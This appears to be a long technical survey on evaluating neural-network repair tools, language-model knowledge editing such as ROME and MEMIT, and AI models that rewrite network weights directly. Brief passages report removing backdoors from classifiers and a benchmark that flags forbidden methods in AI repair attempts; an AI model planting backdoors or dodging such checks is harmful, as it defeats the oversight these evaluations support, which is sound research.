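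Three runs also leave a lot of uncertainty. If the results of k runs have a standard deviation of s, the 95% margin of error for their average is

margin of error = t × s / √k

The margin is about 2.5 standard deviations for three runs (t = 4.30) and 0.7 standard deviations for ten runs (t = 2.26). INNER's repair rate on CIFAR10 was 8.85% with a standard deviation of 6.26 points, so the margin is almost 16 points and the true average could be close to zero.

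Even ten runs may be too few for a tool whose results vary widely. In Kim and colleagues' 2023 program repair study, random search raised the accuracy of one faulty digit classifier from 10% to 52% on average, but with a standard deviation of 41 points. With ten runs, the margin of error on that average is about 29 points. For results like these, the share of runs that succeed is more informative than the average.

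You et al. corrected their significance tests for the large number of comparisons between tools. However, all three runs of each tool repaired the same trained network, so the tests account for the tool's randomness but not for differences between networks. An evaluator who wants to know how a tool would do on another network of the same design has to train several and repair each one.

### Tools that fail or do not apply

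Of the 80 combinations of 16 tools and five datasets, 17 produced no usable model. In ten of these, the tool did not apply to the model; REASSURE, for example, needs a network with at least three consecutive fully connected layers. In two, the tool failed during the repair. In the other five, it lowered accuracy by more than 10%, which You et al. call a "corrupted" result. They exclude all 17 from the averages.

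This omission can reverse a ranking, as three of the model-level tools show:

| Tool | Datasets with a usable result | Average repair rate on those datasets | Average with corrupted results as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable Training | 2 of 5 | 55.1% | 22.0% |
| Apricot | 4 of 5 | 33.5% | 26.8% |
| HUDD | 5 of 5 | 25.2% | 25.2% |

Editable Training falls from first place to last. Its average was high partly because it ruined three networks, and the calculation left out those results.

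All five corrupted results came from model-level tools, so the omission also flatters that whole group. Their average change in accuracy, +0.17%, covers 25 of 30 combinations. If the other five had each lost exactly 10%, the average would be roughly

(25 × 0.17 − 5 × 10) / 30 = −1.5%

The real losses were larger than 10%, so the true average is even lower. On this measure, model-level tools would rank below neuron-level tools, which lost 1.01%, instead of above them.

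The more useful figure depends on whether anyone checks the repaired model. An engineer who tests it on validation images would notice such a loss and restore the original. The corrupted result then counts as zero repairs and no loss of accuracy, though the time is still wasted. If nobody checks, the full loss counts. An evaluator can report both figures.

Cases where a tool does not apply to a model need different treatment, because an engineer can usually find this out in advance and choose another tool. Scoring these cases as zero would penalise a specialised tool for networks it was never meant to repair. It is clearer to report the share of models each tool can handle and compare each pair of tools on the models both can handle. These comparisons still include corrupted results.

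### Equal data, time and tuning

The comparison uses common test sets, but the tools did not all use the same data for repair. Apricot, Editable Training, Arachne and INNER need only the training data, while HUDD, HybridRepair and several others also use new images from the guiding set. On CIFAR10S, the guiding set contains 10,000 images, 22% as many as the training set. Some of HUDD's 5% gain in accuracy there may come from this additional data rather than from its method of selecting failures.

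Two simple baselines would help separate these effects: retraining the network on the combined training and guiding sets, and fine-tuning the existing network on the guiding set. None of the 16 tools is plain fine-tuning, so the comparison does not show whether the specialised methods justify the extra effort.

The tools' running times also differed widely. REASSURE repaired the MNIST network in 13 seconds. On CIFAR10S, 3M-DNN took 47 seconds and Editable Training took 323 hours, while GenMuNN spent 52 hours and repaired nothing. Apricot took 227 hours on CIFAR10, mainly because it trains 20 additional networks. An engineer with that much time could instead let the 20 networks vote on each image, another simple method that Apricot ought to beat. A fair comparison would give every tool the same series of time limits.

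Every tool and baseline should have the same limited number of attempts to find good settings on the validation set. You and colleagues generally used the settings recommended by each tool's creators, but they tried a range of settings when adapting tools based on retraining to new datasets, which may have given those tools an advantage. An equal limit is especially important for fine-tuning, as its results in the fog experiment showed.

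Random search is a useful baseline because it needs no theory about where the fault lies. In the 2023 study, Kim and colleagues compared four methods on 52 cases that all of them could run. HEBO significantly improved the model in 36 cases, BOHB in 35, random search in 33 and AutoTrainer in 27. HEBO's lead of three cases over random search is too small to show that it is better. Even if HEBO had succeeded in every case where random search did, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.25. The cases also include the same faults at several time budgets, so they are not independent.

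A strong baseline also changes how impressive a headline result sounds. Kim and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 repaired models 82% better than the second-best tool. This figure matches the median improvement rates given earlier, in which random search tied for second.

For tools that change weights, the equivalent baseline is to run the same search on randomly chosen neurons. Sun and colleagues tried this with SHARPEN. On a classifier with a backdoor, changing random neurons reduced the attack's success by 0.5%, compared with 99.1% for the neurons SHARPEN selected, so finding the right neurons was essential. On a model that predicts income, changing random neurons reduced unfairness between racial groups by 36%, compared with 91% for the selected ones. Without the baseline, a reader might credit the whole 91% to SHARPEN's method of locating the fault.

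### Plotting trade-offs instead of adding them up

Sun and colleagues rank repair tools by a single score, which is the percentage change in accuracy minus the percentage change in the fault. A tool that removes 90% of a backdoor and lowers accuracy by 5% scores −5 + 90 = 85. The score gives equal weight to 1% of accuracy and 1% of the fault, so it hides large differences between repairs. On one network, SHARPEN removed 99.84% of a backdoor's effect but lowered accuracy by 11.3%, for a score of 88.54. APRNN removed 88.23% and lowered accuracy by only 0.12%, for a score of 88.11. These scores are almost equal, though most users would strongly prefer one repair to the other.

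A repair that destroys the model can even score higher than no repair. Suppose a repair makes a CIFAR-10 classifier with 86% accuracy label every image as a truck. If the attacker's chosen label is "airplane", the backdoor never works, a reduction of 100%. Accuracy falls to 10%, a relative loss of 88%. This repair scores about 12, while leaving the original model alone scores zero. AI-Lancet came close to this result in one test, where it removed the backdoor completely, lost 71.64% of the accuracy and still scored 28.36.

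Combining numbers also makes mistakes harder to notice. Sun and colleagues report that INNER raises the accuracy of a traffic sign classifier by 19.86% from 86.89%, which would put it above 100%. A missing minus sign would explain the figure. Restoring it would lower INNER's average score on that network from 94.0 to 80.8 and increase SHARPEN's lead over its best competitor from 10.6 points to 14.5.

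A plot avoids the need to fix an exchange rate between benefits and harm. The evaluator puts the repair rate on one axis and the negative flip rate on the other, and marks each tool as a point. One tool dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. These are the results of five tools on MNIST, with HUDD's repair rate calculated from its accuracy and negative flip rate:

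| Tool | Repair rate | Negative flip rate | Attack success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | 74% | 0.39% | 23.2% | 13 h 46 min |
| HUDD | About 50% | 0.33% | 86.5% | 1 min 5 s |
| DeepRepair | 23% | 0.37% | 84.8% | 1 h 10 min |
| INNER | 22% | 1.77% | 99.7% | 35 s |
| FSGMix | 18% | 0.25% | 82.3% | 9 min 5 s |

On repairs and negative flips alone, HUDD dominates DeepRepair and INNER. Apricot, HUDD and FSGMix are then the reasonable choices, depending on how much the user minds new errors. If time also counts, INNER becomes a reasonable choice because it is the fastest. If attack success counts as well, so does DeepRepair, because it is 1.7 points better than HUDD on that measure, though this difference can't be distinguished from chance with only three runs. When all four measures count, no tool dominates any other.

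Before seeing the results, the evaluator has to decide which measures matter and how large a difference must be to count. Most users find it easier to set limits on some measures than to assign a weight to each. For example, among tools that change at most 0.5% of answers from right to wrong and take at most two hours, HUDD repairs the most errors. Without the time limit, Apricot does.

Many tools also have a setting that trades repairs against new errors, such as the penalty for breaking right answers in Fujitsu's tool. Evaluators can vary this setting and plot each tool as a curve instead of a single point, which shows whether one tool is better across the whole range or only at its default setting.

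The original and repaired models can also be combined. You et al. did this by averaging the two models' probabilities, among other methods, and found that it reduced the side effects of Apricot's repair on UTKFace while keeping accuracy fairly high. But the system must run both models for every image, so a plot that includes such combinations should also show how much computation each prediction takes.

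## Scoring corrections to what a language model says

Model editing changes some of a language model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. The old answer may be wrong or out of date, such as the name of a former president. Evaluating an edit takes more than one test question, because users may word the question differently, ask about something that follows from the new answer, or ask about something unrelated.

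### How ROME and MEMIT change a fact

Kevin Meng and colleagues developed two editing tools that many others build on. ROME (2022) changes one fact at a time, and MEMIT (2023) can change thousands at once. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the approach with an edit that makes a model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French". Researchers often use false claims like this one because the model can't have already learned them.

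The tool edits a layer where changing the numbers for the last token of the subject, "Darrieux", strongly affects the answer. For that token, the layer's weights W turn a list of numbers k, called the key, into another list, Wk. The tool first searches for a list v that would make the model answer "English". It then adds a change Δ to the weights so that (W + Δ)k is close to v.

The smallest change that does this exactly also shifts the layer's output for any other key k′:

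shift = (v − Wk) × (k · k′) / (k · k)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If k is (2, 1), a fact with the key (1, −2) is unaffected, but one with the key (1, 0) receives 40% of the shift. ROME and MEMIT limit these side effects by choosing a change that also roughly preserves the outputs for a large sample of existing keys.

### One edit and its scores

Evaluators usually score reliability, generalization and locality. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth score, portability, which many studies leave out. The first three questions below come from *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The edit supplies the name of the photographer Grete Stern's spouse.

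| Score | Test question | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | To whom was Grete Stern married? | Horacio Coppola |
| Generalization | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | Horacio Coppola |
| Locality | When was the clock tower built in London? | Whatever the model answered before |
| Portability | In which city was Grete Stern's husband born? | Buenos Aires |

Each score is the share of such questions that the edited model passes. The portability question is fair only if the model can already give Coppola's birthplace correctly, which the evaluator can check by asking for it directly.

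The London question is an easy test of locality because it has nothing to do with the edit. "Where was Grete Stern born?" is harder because it shares a subject with the edited fact. The locality score also depends on what the model's answers are compared with. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) define the score in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* as the share of answers to unrelated questions that stay the same, but they report 38% for an unedited model, which should score 100% by that definition. They probably compared the answers with the dataset's labels instead. If so, their figures measure accuracy on unrelated questions and can't show how many answers changed.

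Separate averages can also hide how many edits pass every test. If 90% of edits pass the reliability test, 80% pass generalization and 95% pass locality, the share that pass all three could be from 65% to 80%.

### Assistance that inflates the scores

Many evaluations use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding words at every step. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", but the edited model begins with "Marie". Without teacher forcing, it would write "Marie Curie". With teacher forcing, the evaluator replaces "Marie" with "Wilhelm" and has the model predict the next word. The model may then produce "Conrad" and "Röntgen", scoring 67% for getting two of the three words right.

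Teacher forcing can produce a high score even when the model has not been edited. In tests by Gu and colleagues, an unedited Llama 3 model scored 45.7% with teacher forcing and 18.1% when it had to write the exact answer itself.

Evaluators may also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hides whatever the model would have written next. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model that should have answered "April 1st" wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Another model wrote Röntgen's name over and over.

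A third practice is to count an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. An edit passes this test if the new answer has a probability of 2% and the old one 1%, even though the model almost always gives some other answer.

To measure the effect of assistance, Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets. They edited three language models with six methods, using only questions the model had got wrong, and restored the original model before each edit. They scored every edit in two ways. In the assisted procedure, they gave the model the bare question, used teacher forcing, cut the answer to the right length and counted matching tokens. In the free procedure, they gave the model ordinary instructions and let it generate an answer until it stopped on its own, and another language model judged the result.

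These are the reliability scores for Llama 3 on QAEdit. FT-M fine-tunes a selected layer, while WISE and GRACE store edits in additional components:

| Method | Assisted | Free |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% |
| FT-M | 100% | 56.0% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% |

Averaged over all models and methods, reliability on QAEdit fell from 95.6% to 38.9%, and success on rephrased questions fell from 77.9% to 35.1%. Reliability also fell on two older benchmarks, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. The harder questions in QAEdit are therefore not the main reason for the low scores.

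Yang and colleagues also changed one part of the procedure at a time. For FT-M with bare questions, replacing teacher forcing with free generation made no difference as long as they still cut the answer to the right length. When they let the output run until the model stopped on its own, FT-M's score fell from 100% to 20% and ROME's from 95% to 48%. Many of these edits had made the model produce the right answer but not stop after it. A user would still receive a bad answer, but the remedy differs from the one for an edit that never worked.

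Yang and colleagues found that the judge's verdicts agreed better with people's than exact matching did, but the judge can introduce errors of its own. Gu and colleagues object that such judges are sensitive to the wording of their instructions. The scoring method can greatly change the measured success rate. For RLEdit, which trains a second network to produce the weight changes, Gu and colleagues measured success at 93.6% with teacher forcing, 72.5% with exact matching of freely written answers and 58.9% with a judge.

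Another reason to avoid teacher forcing is that it can overstate how well an edit worked on a model that reasons in writing before it answers. *CRANE* (2026) describes an edit meant to make such a model identify a picture of a Mexican university library as an Oxford college. The edit scored almost perfectly under teacher forcing, but when the model wrote freely, it recognised the library in its reasoning and rejected the edit.

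### Edits that overfit the edited phrase

An edited model may give the new answer to questions that merely resemble the edited one. *REACT* (2025) describes an edit that changed the basketball player Luka Dončić's team to the Lakers. When asked about his teammates, the edited model gave "Lakers" a high probability. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) measured this effect on multi-step questions for which the edited answer was usually wrong. After edits with ROME, GPT-J gave the edited answer an average probability of 41%.

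One likely cause is that the tools raise the probability of the new answer too much. According to *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025), three unedited models recalled facts with average probabilities of 39% to 52%, while edited facts reached 98% to 99%.

Liu and colleagues used a very simple test for overfitting. After teaching a model that Darrieux's mother language is English, they asked it to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The answer should no longer be "English". They tried this with nine editing methods on Llama 3 and counted how often the model gave the new answer anyway:

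| Dataset | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% |
| Multi-CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65–78% | 4–8% |

They conclude that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets. The last row does not support this, because the models in that row rarely gave the new answer after "is not".

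The design of these tools helps to explain the other rows. The models process text from left to right, so the numbers they compute for "Darrieux" cannot depend on the words that follow. The key is therefore the same whether the sentence continues with "is" or "is not", and the edited layer pushes towards "English" in both cases. Only the processing of later words can take the "not" into account. But language models may also ignore negation in unedited facts. To separate the two effects, an evaluator can check how often the unedited model gives the same answer after "is not" as it does after "is".

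In a second test, the models labeled statements of the new facts as true or false. MEMIT's edits to the model Qwen2.5 produced the new answer for 93% of Multi-CounterFact prompts, but the edited model labeled only 37% of the matching statements true. Every statement expressed an edited fact, so a model that always answered "true" would score 100%. Another method, EMMET, produced the new answer for only 38% of MQuAKE prompts but scored 74% on the statements. Adding false statements to the test would show whether such a model can distinguish them from true ones.

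Gu and colleagues instead used multiple-choice questions that offered both the old answer and the new one. The unedited model chose the new answer 34% of the time. After RLEdit's edits, it chose the new answer only 42% of the time, although it wrote that answer in 72.5% of cases. With AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, the figures were 79% in multiple choice and 78% in writing. Gu and colleagues take a gap between the two scores as evidence that the original knowledge is still there. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) similarly argues that ROME and MEMIT edits do not erase the old fact but work by making the model attend too strongly to certain words.

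### Better methods

Later work fixed some of these failures with ordinary training techniques. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *The Mirage of Model Editing*, adds an end marker to every answer during editing so that the model learns when to stop. Yang, Tang and colleagues also noticed that earlier studies had fine-tuned a model on one fact until it had memorised it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Going through all the facts repeatedly instead raised FT-M's success on 1,000 ZsRE edits from 75.3% to 99.7% when the model wrote its answers freely.

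Their own method, LocFT-BF, also processes facts in groups and changes only a small part of the model. After 3,000 ZsRE edits, Llama 3 gave 99.0% of the new answers, and 75.8% when they rephrased the questions. Its average on five general tests barely changed, from 57.3% to 57.0%. After 100,000 edits, a model nine times as large gave 99.8% of the new answers, and 57.6% when they rephrased the questions. Its general score fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

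Rephrased questions remain LocFT-BF's main weakness. It scored only 33% on them in CounterFact, which puts irrelevant text before the question. Adding random text to the training questions raised the score to 51%.

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) estimates which weight changes would most affect the model's predictions on ordinary text and removes them from the edit. The table shows results for Llama 3 after 3,000 ZsRE edits, again with the model writing freely. It covers the knowledge test MMLU, the mathematics test GSM8K, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

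| Method | New answers, with instructions | New answers, bare question | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 2.1% | 2.9% | 69.5% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 69.5% | 76.0% | 50.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 52.7% | 45.5% | 46.3% |
| LocFT-BF | 69.5% | 25.2% | 69.5% | 75.5% | 51.6% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 22.9% | 0% | 51.3% |

LocFT-BF scores far below the 99.0% its creators reported for the same model, dataset and number of edits. AlphaEdit's results differ much less between the two studies (64.5% in the earlier one), so a generally stricter test probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If Ikram and colleagues left out the end marker, that might explain it. In both studies the researchers' own method scored highest, and only an independent comparison with the same settings could show which method is better.

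### Harm from many edits

An edit that does no visible damage alone can still contribute to a collapse. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another, without restoring the model. FT-M's average reliability in free writing was 40.5%, while the other methods averaged about 3%. Yang and colleagues report 9.3% for the other methods, but their table shows that this figure includes FT-M. GRACE left every unrelated answer unchanged but gave at most 2.2% of the new answers, so a perfect locality score can mean that the edits had little effect.

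Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3. Calculating all the edits together from the original weights still worked with 10,000. To explain the difference, they derive limits on how far the weights can drift. If a method ignores earlier edits, each new one can add a change of up to some size c, so the limit after t edits grows in proportion to t. If it takes earlier edits into account, the limit grows roughly as

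c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t)

After 10,000 edits, the first limit is 10,000c and the second is about 10c. These worst-case limits do not predict when a model will fail. The second limit rises by only 9% between 1,000 and 2,000 edits, yet AlphaEdit, which takes earlier edits into account, had failed by 2,000. The proposed remedy keeps a running total of the keys from earlier edits and uses it to get the same weights as calculating all the edits together. The drift then stays within a fixed limit, apart from rounding errors.

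AlphaEdit was supposed to prevent such harm by allowing only changes that leave existing knowledge unaffected. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit can do this only approximately. Each edit slightly alters the outputs for existing facts, and the accumulated alterations are often larger than MEMIT's.

Evaluators run general tests before and after editing to detect the damage, but some tests are insensitive to it. Ikram and colleagues found that MEMIT's edits destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics and reduced its MMLU score to about the level of guessing, but its TruthfulQA score rose slightly.

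Even a sensitive test can miss harm to a different skill. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested five combinations of model and editing method with 1,000 edits each. Three fell to chance on MMLU, although reliability stayed at 100% and locality looked normal. A fourth, which used a cautious form of LoRA, scored 62.75% on MMLU both before and after editing. Anand then asked this model about unedited facts and gave it a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for each. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. The test was deliberately hard, since real searches seldom return so many conflicting documents.

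The model's answers may have changed even though its MMLU score did not, because gains and losses can cancel. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had tripled.

Facts that change more than once pose a further difficulty. In three rounds, Gu and colleagues taught models 1,000 facts, replaced them with false ones and then restored the originals. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the intended answer in 79% of multiple-choice questions after the first round, but in only 57% after each of the next two.

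Newer methods preserve a model's general abilities through more edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that most general test scores were similar to the original model's after 10,000 successive edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) retained over 96% of the average general score after 5,000, although the score on a test of recognising paraphrases fell more. LocFT-BF's 100,000 edits are not directly comparable, because it trains on all the facts together. If new facts keep arriving, its creators suggest training again on the whole collection. At their reported 0.27 seconds per fact, retraining from the original model after each of 3,000 new facts would take about 14 days in total. Retraining after every 100 new facts would take about three and a half hours in total.

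A simpler alternative is to leave the weights alone, store the new facts as text and add the relevant ones to the prompt. Ren and colleagues report that this kind of retrieval did better than every weight-editing method they tested, under all conditions. Retrieval makes prompts longer and depends on finding the right text, but an editing tool should have to beat it.

### A checklist for normal use

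1. Put every test question to the unedited model first, and report how many of the new answers it already gives.
2. Use the instructions that real users' questions will come with. Let the model write freely and stop by itself, then judge the whole answer and check a sample of the verdicts by hand.
3. Rephrase each question in several ways that the editing tool has not seen, including with unrelated text in front.
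4. Ask other questions about the same subject, negated questions, and true-or-false questions with both kinds of statement.
5. Ask about consequences of the new fact, after confirming that the model knows the other facts involved.
6. Compare unrelated answers with the original model's. Add general tests that a damaged model would fail, and at least one test of the job the model will do.
7. Apply edits in the sequence and group sizes expected in use, and retest the earliest ones along the way. Repeat with the edits in a different order, which alone changed the harm more than threefold in one of Anand's experiments.
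8. Give retrieval and well-tuned fine-tuning the same facts, and include the cost of later updates.
9. Report the share of edits that pass every test, as well as the separate scores.

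## Evaluating language models that repair weights

In late 2026, researchers began testing whether a general-purpose language model can repair a neural network by reading its weights and writing new ones, without gradient training. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) calls this "weight-space programming". The language model usually works in a Python session, where it can inspect the weights, calculate changes and run the faulty network a limited number of times. It decides what to change and how, whereas an editing tool such as ROME applies one formula to every fact.

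That freedom makes a successful repair harder to interpret. The language model may have understood the fault, but it may also have tried several edits and kept the best, or noticed a clue that the researchers left by accident. The numerical operation may also have worked regardless of who chose it. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a better benchmark score may come from search instead of understanding. Evaluators therefore need comparisons that separate these explanations.

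### The first repairs

Takehi and colleagues report two repairs by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. The first was to a network driving a simulated car that had to back up before jumping a ramp. The network had failed in all 256 trial runs. Astra read the weights and rewrote 3.5% of them, about 6,000 numbers, in a single reply and without running the network. The repaired network succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, calls this measurement solid but points out that it covers one task and one edit.

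The second repair was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it reaches its token limit. Astra could run the model up to 50 times on batches of practice problems. Astra found a direction in the model's internal numbers that accompanied repetition, and subtracted it from 64 columns of weights in each of two layers. This changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

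| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The edit removed an obstacle but did not add mathematical skill. Astra could not do the same for Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops. Gemma's mathematics score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at most. Astra also had help diagnosing Qwen. The prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem, according to *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026).

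Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once for each budget, so chance could have strongly affected their results. Maier notes that the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1% with 25 runs of the model instead of 50. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra search for a repair of the same model three times, and the MATH-500 score rose by 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 percentage points.

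Hu and colleagues ran 16 searches covering seven benchmarks and two sizes of model. In six of them, Astra kept the original weights. This was clearly right in one case, where an edit to the larger model had gained 29.7 points on the development problems but lost 0.35 points on MATH-500. The larger model already scored 97.7% on that test, so there was little to repair.

### Simpler ways to stop the loops

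Qwen's starting score of 7.9% was measured with its "thinking" mode on, in which the model reasons at length before answering. This mode is off by default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent test in which the unedited model scored between 44% and 52% with thinking off and the same token limit. Turning thinking off therefore improved the score about as much as the repair did. A user who wants the long reasoning would still need the repair, but an evaluator should report both results.

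Gradient training is another obvious baseline. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, fine-tuned between 140 and 139,750 of the model's weights on its own correct answers, which took two to nine minutes on one GPU. With the original limit of 32,768 tokens, the fine-tuned models scored up to 45.7% on MATH-500, while Astra's edit scored 52.1% in the same test. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, fine-tuning did better, scoring 39.5% to the edit's 6.7%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of the fine-tuning edit scored 62.2% at the full limit, so each repair fixes something the other does not.

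Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, replaced most of Astra's search with linear programming, the technique behind Provable Repair. Astra had spent about eight hours choosing which weights to change and by how much. A couple of calculations, each taking about a minute, did the same job and changed an eighth as many weights.

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, and wrote the grading rules for each experiment in advance. Claude raised Qwen's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 51.4% with 10 runs of the model, 55.2% with 25 and 58.1% with 50. But its edits worked differently from Astra's. They changed the last stage of the network, which made token choice more random and altered the scores of the word "Wait" and the marker that ends the model's reasoning.

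Kundu then tested the extra randomness alone, and the MATH-500 score rose to between 21% and 22%, about a third of the gain. A user could get this part of the improvement without editing any weights by raising the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens.

Claude also repaired two control networks. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% for the network that drives a car up a hill, and from 0% to 85.6% for the one that lands a spacecraft. Both edited networks followed a textbook method, so Claude may have replaced the faulty strategy with a familiar one instead of working out what was wrong with it. The repairs are just as useful for these two tasks, but they are weaker evidence about networks whose task has no known solution.

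Remembering facts about common datasets also seems to help language models read networks. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) cites an audit of small image classifiers in which language models relied largely on such memories and on arithmetic in the outermost layers.

### WeightBench's repair tasks

WeightBench, a benchmark by Marasini and colleagues, limits how much a language model can achieve by trial and error. Of its 42 tasks, 13 are repairs, such as stopping a language model from repeating itself, making one flatter its users less, or correcting a failing control network. The software records every run of the faulty network. If it detects a forbidden method, such as gradient training, the attempt scores zero until a person reviews it.

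The score combines the benefit of an edit with its costs:

score = G × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1U) × (1 − 0.1C)

G is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, and D is the drop in performance on other tests. U is the share of the edit allowance that the language model used, and C is the share it used of its allowance for running the network. For example, an edit might achieve 80% of the possible improvement, lower performance on other tests by five percentage points and use half of each allowance. Its score is 0.8 × 0.894 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.65. Because the factors multiply, an edit that achieves no improvement scores zero, however small it is.

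GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, did not attempt the four tasks about reasoning loops, so its published repair average of 0.571 is not comparable with those of the other models. However, Marasini and colleagues give overall scores with and without these tasks, from which a reader can calculate averages for the nine repair tasks that all five models attempted:

| Model | All 13 repair tasks | Nine shared tasks (approximate) |
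|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | – | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.19 | 0.27 |

On the shared tasks, GPT-6.1-sol's lead over Opus falls from 0.17 to 0.11, and Sonnet overtakes Opus. Sonnet's lead may not be real, because 11 of Opus's 77 runs on the whole benchmark were awaiting review and counted as zero, compared with one of Sonnet's. By the same arithmetic, average scores on the four loop tasks were roughly 0.3 for Opus, 0.1 for Sonnet, and zero for Haiku and DeepSeek. Stopping reasoning loops, the repair that made Astra's work famous, was therefore especially hard for these models under WeightBench's restrictions.

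In another group of tasks, the model must judge whether an edit is possible at all. The Claude models did no better than guessing, which suggests that they would be poor at deciding when to give up on a repair.

### Twenty sessions on five small models

Bolla and colleagues designed their study to separate the language model's choices from the operation that carries them out. The main fault they used, described earlier, adds a disturbance to 64 columns of weights in each of two layers. They ran three sessions with this fault on each of five small models, and five more sessions on SmolLM2 with other faults.

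In each session, a language model saw the damaged model's outputs on up to eight prompts, along with statistics about its weights and internal activity. It then chose which layers and columns to change, how to estimate the direction of the damage and how strongly to remove it. A program carried out the edit on the chosen columns with a fixed formula:

W_repaired = W − αuuᵀW

The vector u is the estimated direction, with length 1, and uuᵀW contains the part of each column of W that points along u. With α = 1, the formula removes all of this part, as in the earlier example, where (4, 2) became (0, 2).

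In each session, the language model could evaluate up to five candidate edits on 32 development prompts, and each candidate started from the same damaged weights. The model used three or four evaluations, then committed to one edit. Bolla and colleagues tested this edit on two further sets of 64 prompts, Test A and Test B.

They compared the language model with three methods that used the same formula. A fixed rule always estimated the direction in the same way and edited the two most suspicious layers. A scripted search tried five candidates in a set order. A black-box search also had five evaluations and used the earlier results to choose the later candidates. These are the average scores on Test A:

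| Model | Original | Damaged | Fixed rule | Scripted search | Black-box search | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 65.6% | 65.1% | 63.0% | 65.1% | 64.6% | 63.0% |
| PubMedBERT | 71.9% | 71.9% | 72.4% | 72.4% | 74.5% | 71.9% |
| SmolLM2 | 75.0% | 2.1% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Pythia | 70.3% | 0% | 66.1% | 66.1% | 0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 76.6% | 0% | 54.2% | 75.5% | 76.6% | 76.6% |

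The language model clearly beat the fixed rule only on Qwen2.5, and that lead comes from a single session. After the first edit in that session, Qwen2.5 got 6 of the 64 test prompts right. The language model saw a poor development score, so it kept the same layers but estimated the direction differently, and Qwen2.5 then got 49 right. However, the scripted search did almost as well on average, so trying several candidates mattered more than having a language model choose them.

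Harder faults gave a similar result. When the fault covered 256 columns per layer in SmolLM2, the language model and the scripted search both reached 73.4%, while the black-box search stayed at zero. When the fault covered four layers, the language model reached 76.6%, the scripted search 71.9% and the black-box search 29.7%. The black-box search edited only two layers, which probably explains much of its failure on the four-layer fault. Each of these faults had only one session.

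A separate experiment with a compound fault helps distinguish the language model's contribution from that of the repair operations it was given. Bolla and colleagues also damaged an attention head, a part of the network that combines information from different words, and changed the scale of two layers. With only the column formula, average accuracy over the five models was 25.3%, barely above the damaged models' 24.9%. With two more operations suited to the other damage, the language model's edits raised it to 71.25%, close to the original 71.9%. A script that chose from a matched set of three candidates also reached 71.25%.

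The wider choice of operations therefore accounts for about 46 points, and the language model's selection of a candidate adds nothing. Because the candidates were matched, this comparison tests only selection, not how well a language model can devise candidates when nobody supplies suitable operations.

These operations work especially well on planted damage. When Bolla and colleagues instead damaged models through three kinds of bad fine-tuning, scripted repairs changed average accuracy by at most 0.6 points, while fine-tuning with LoRA raised it to between 72% and 77%.

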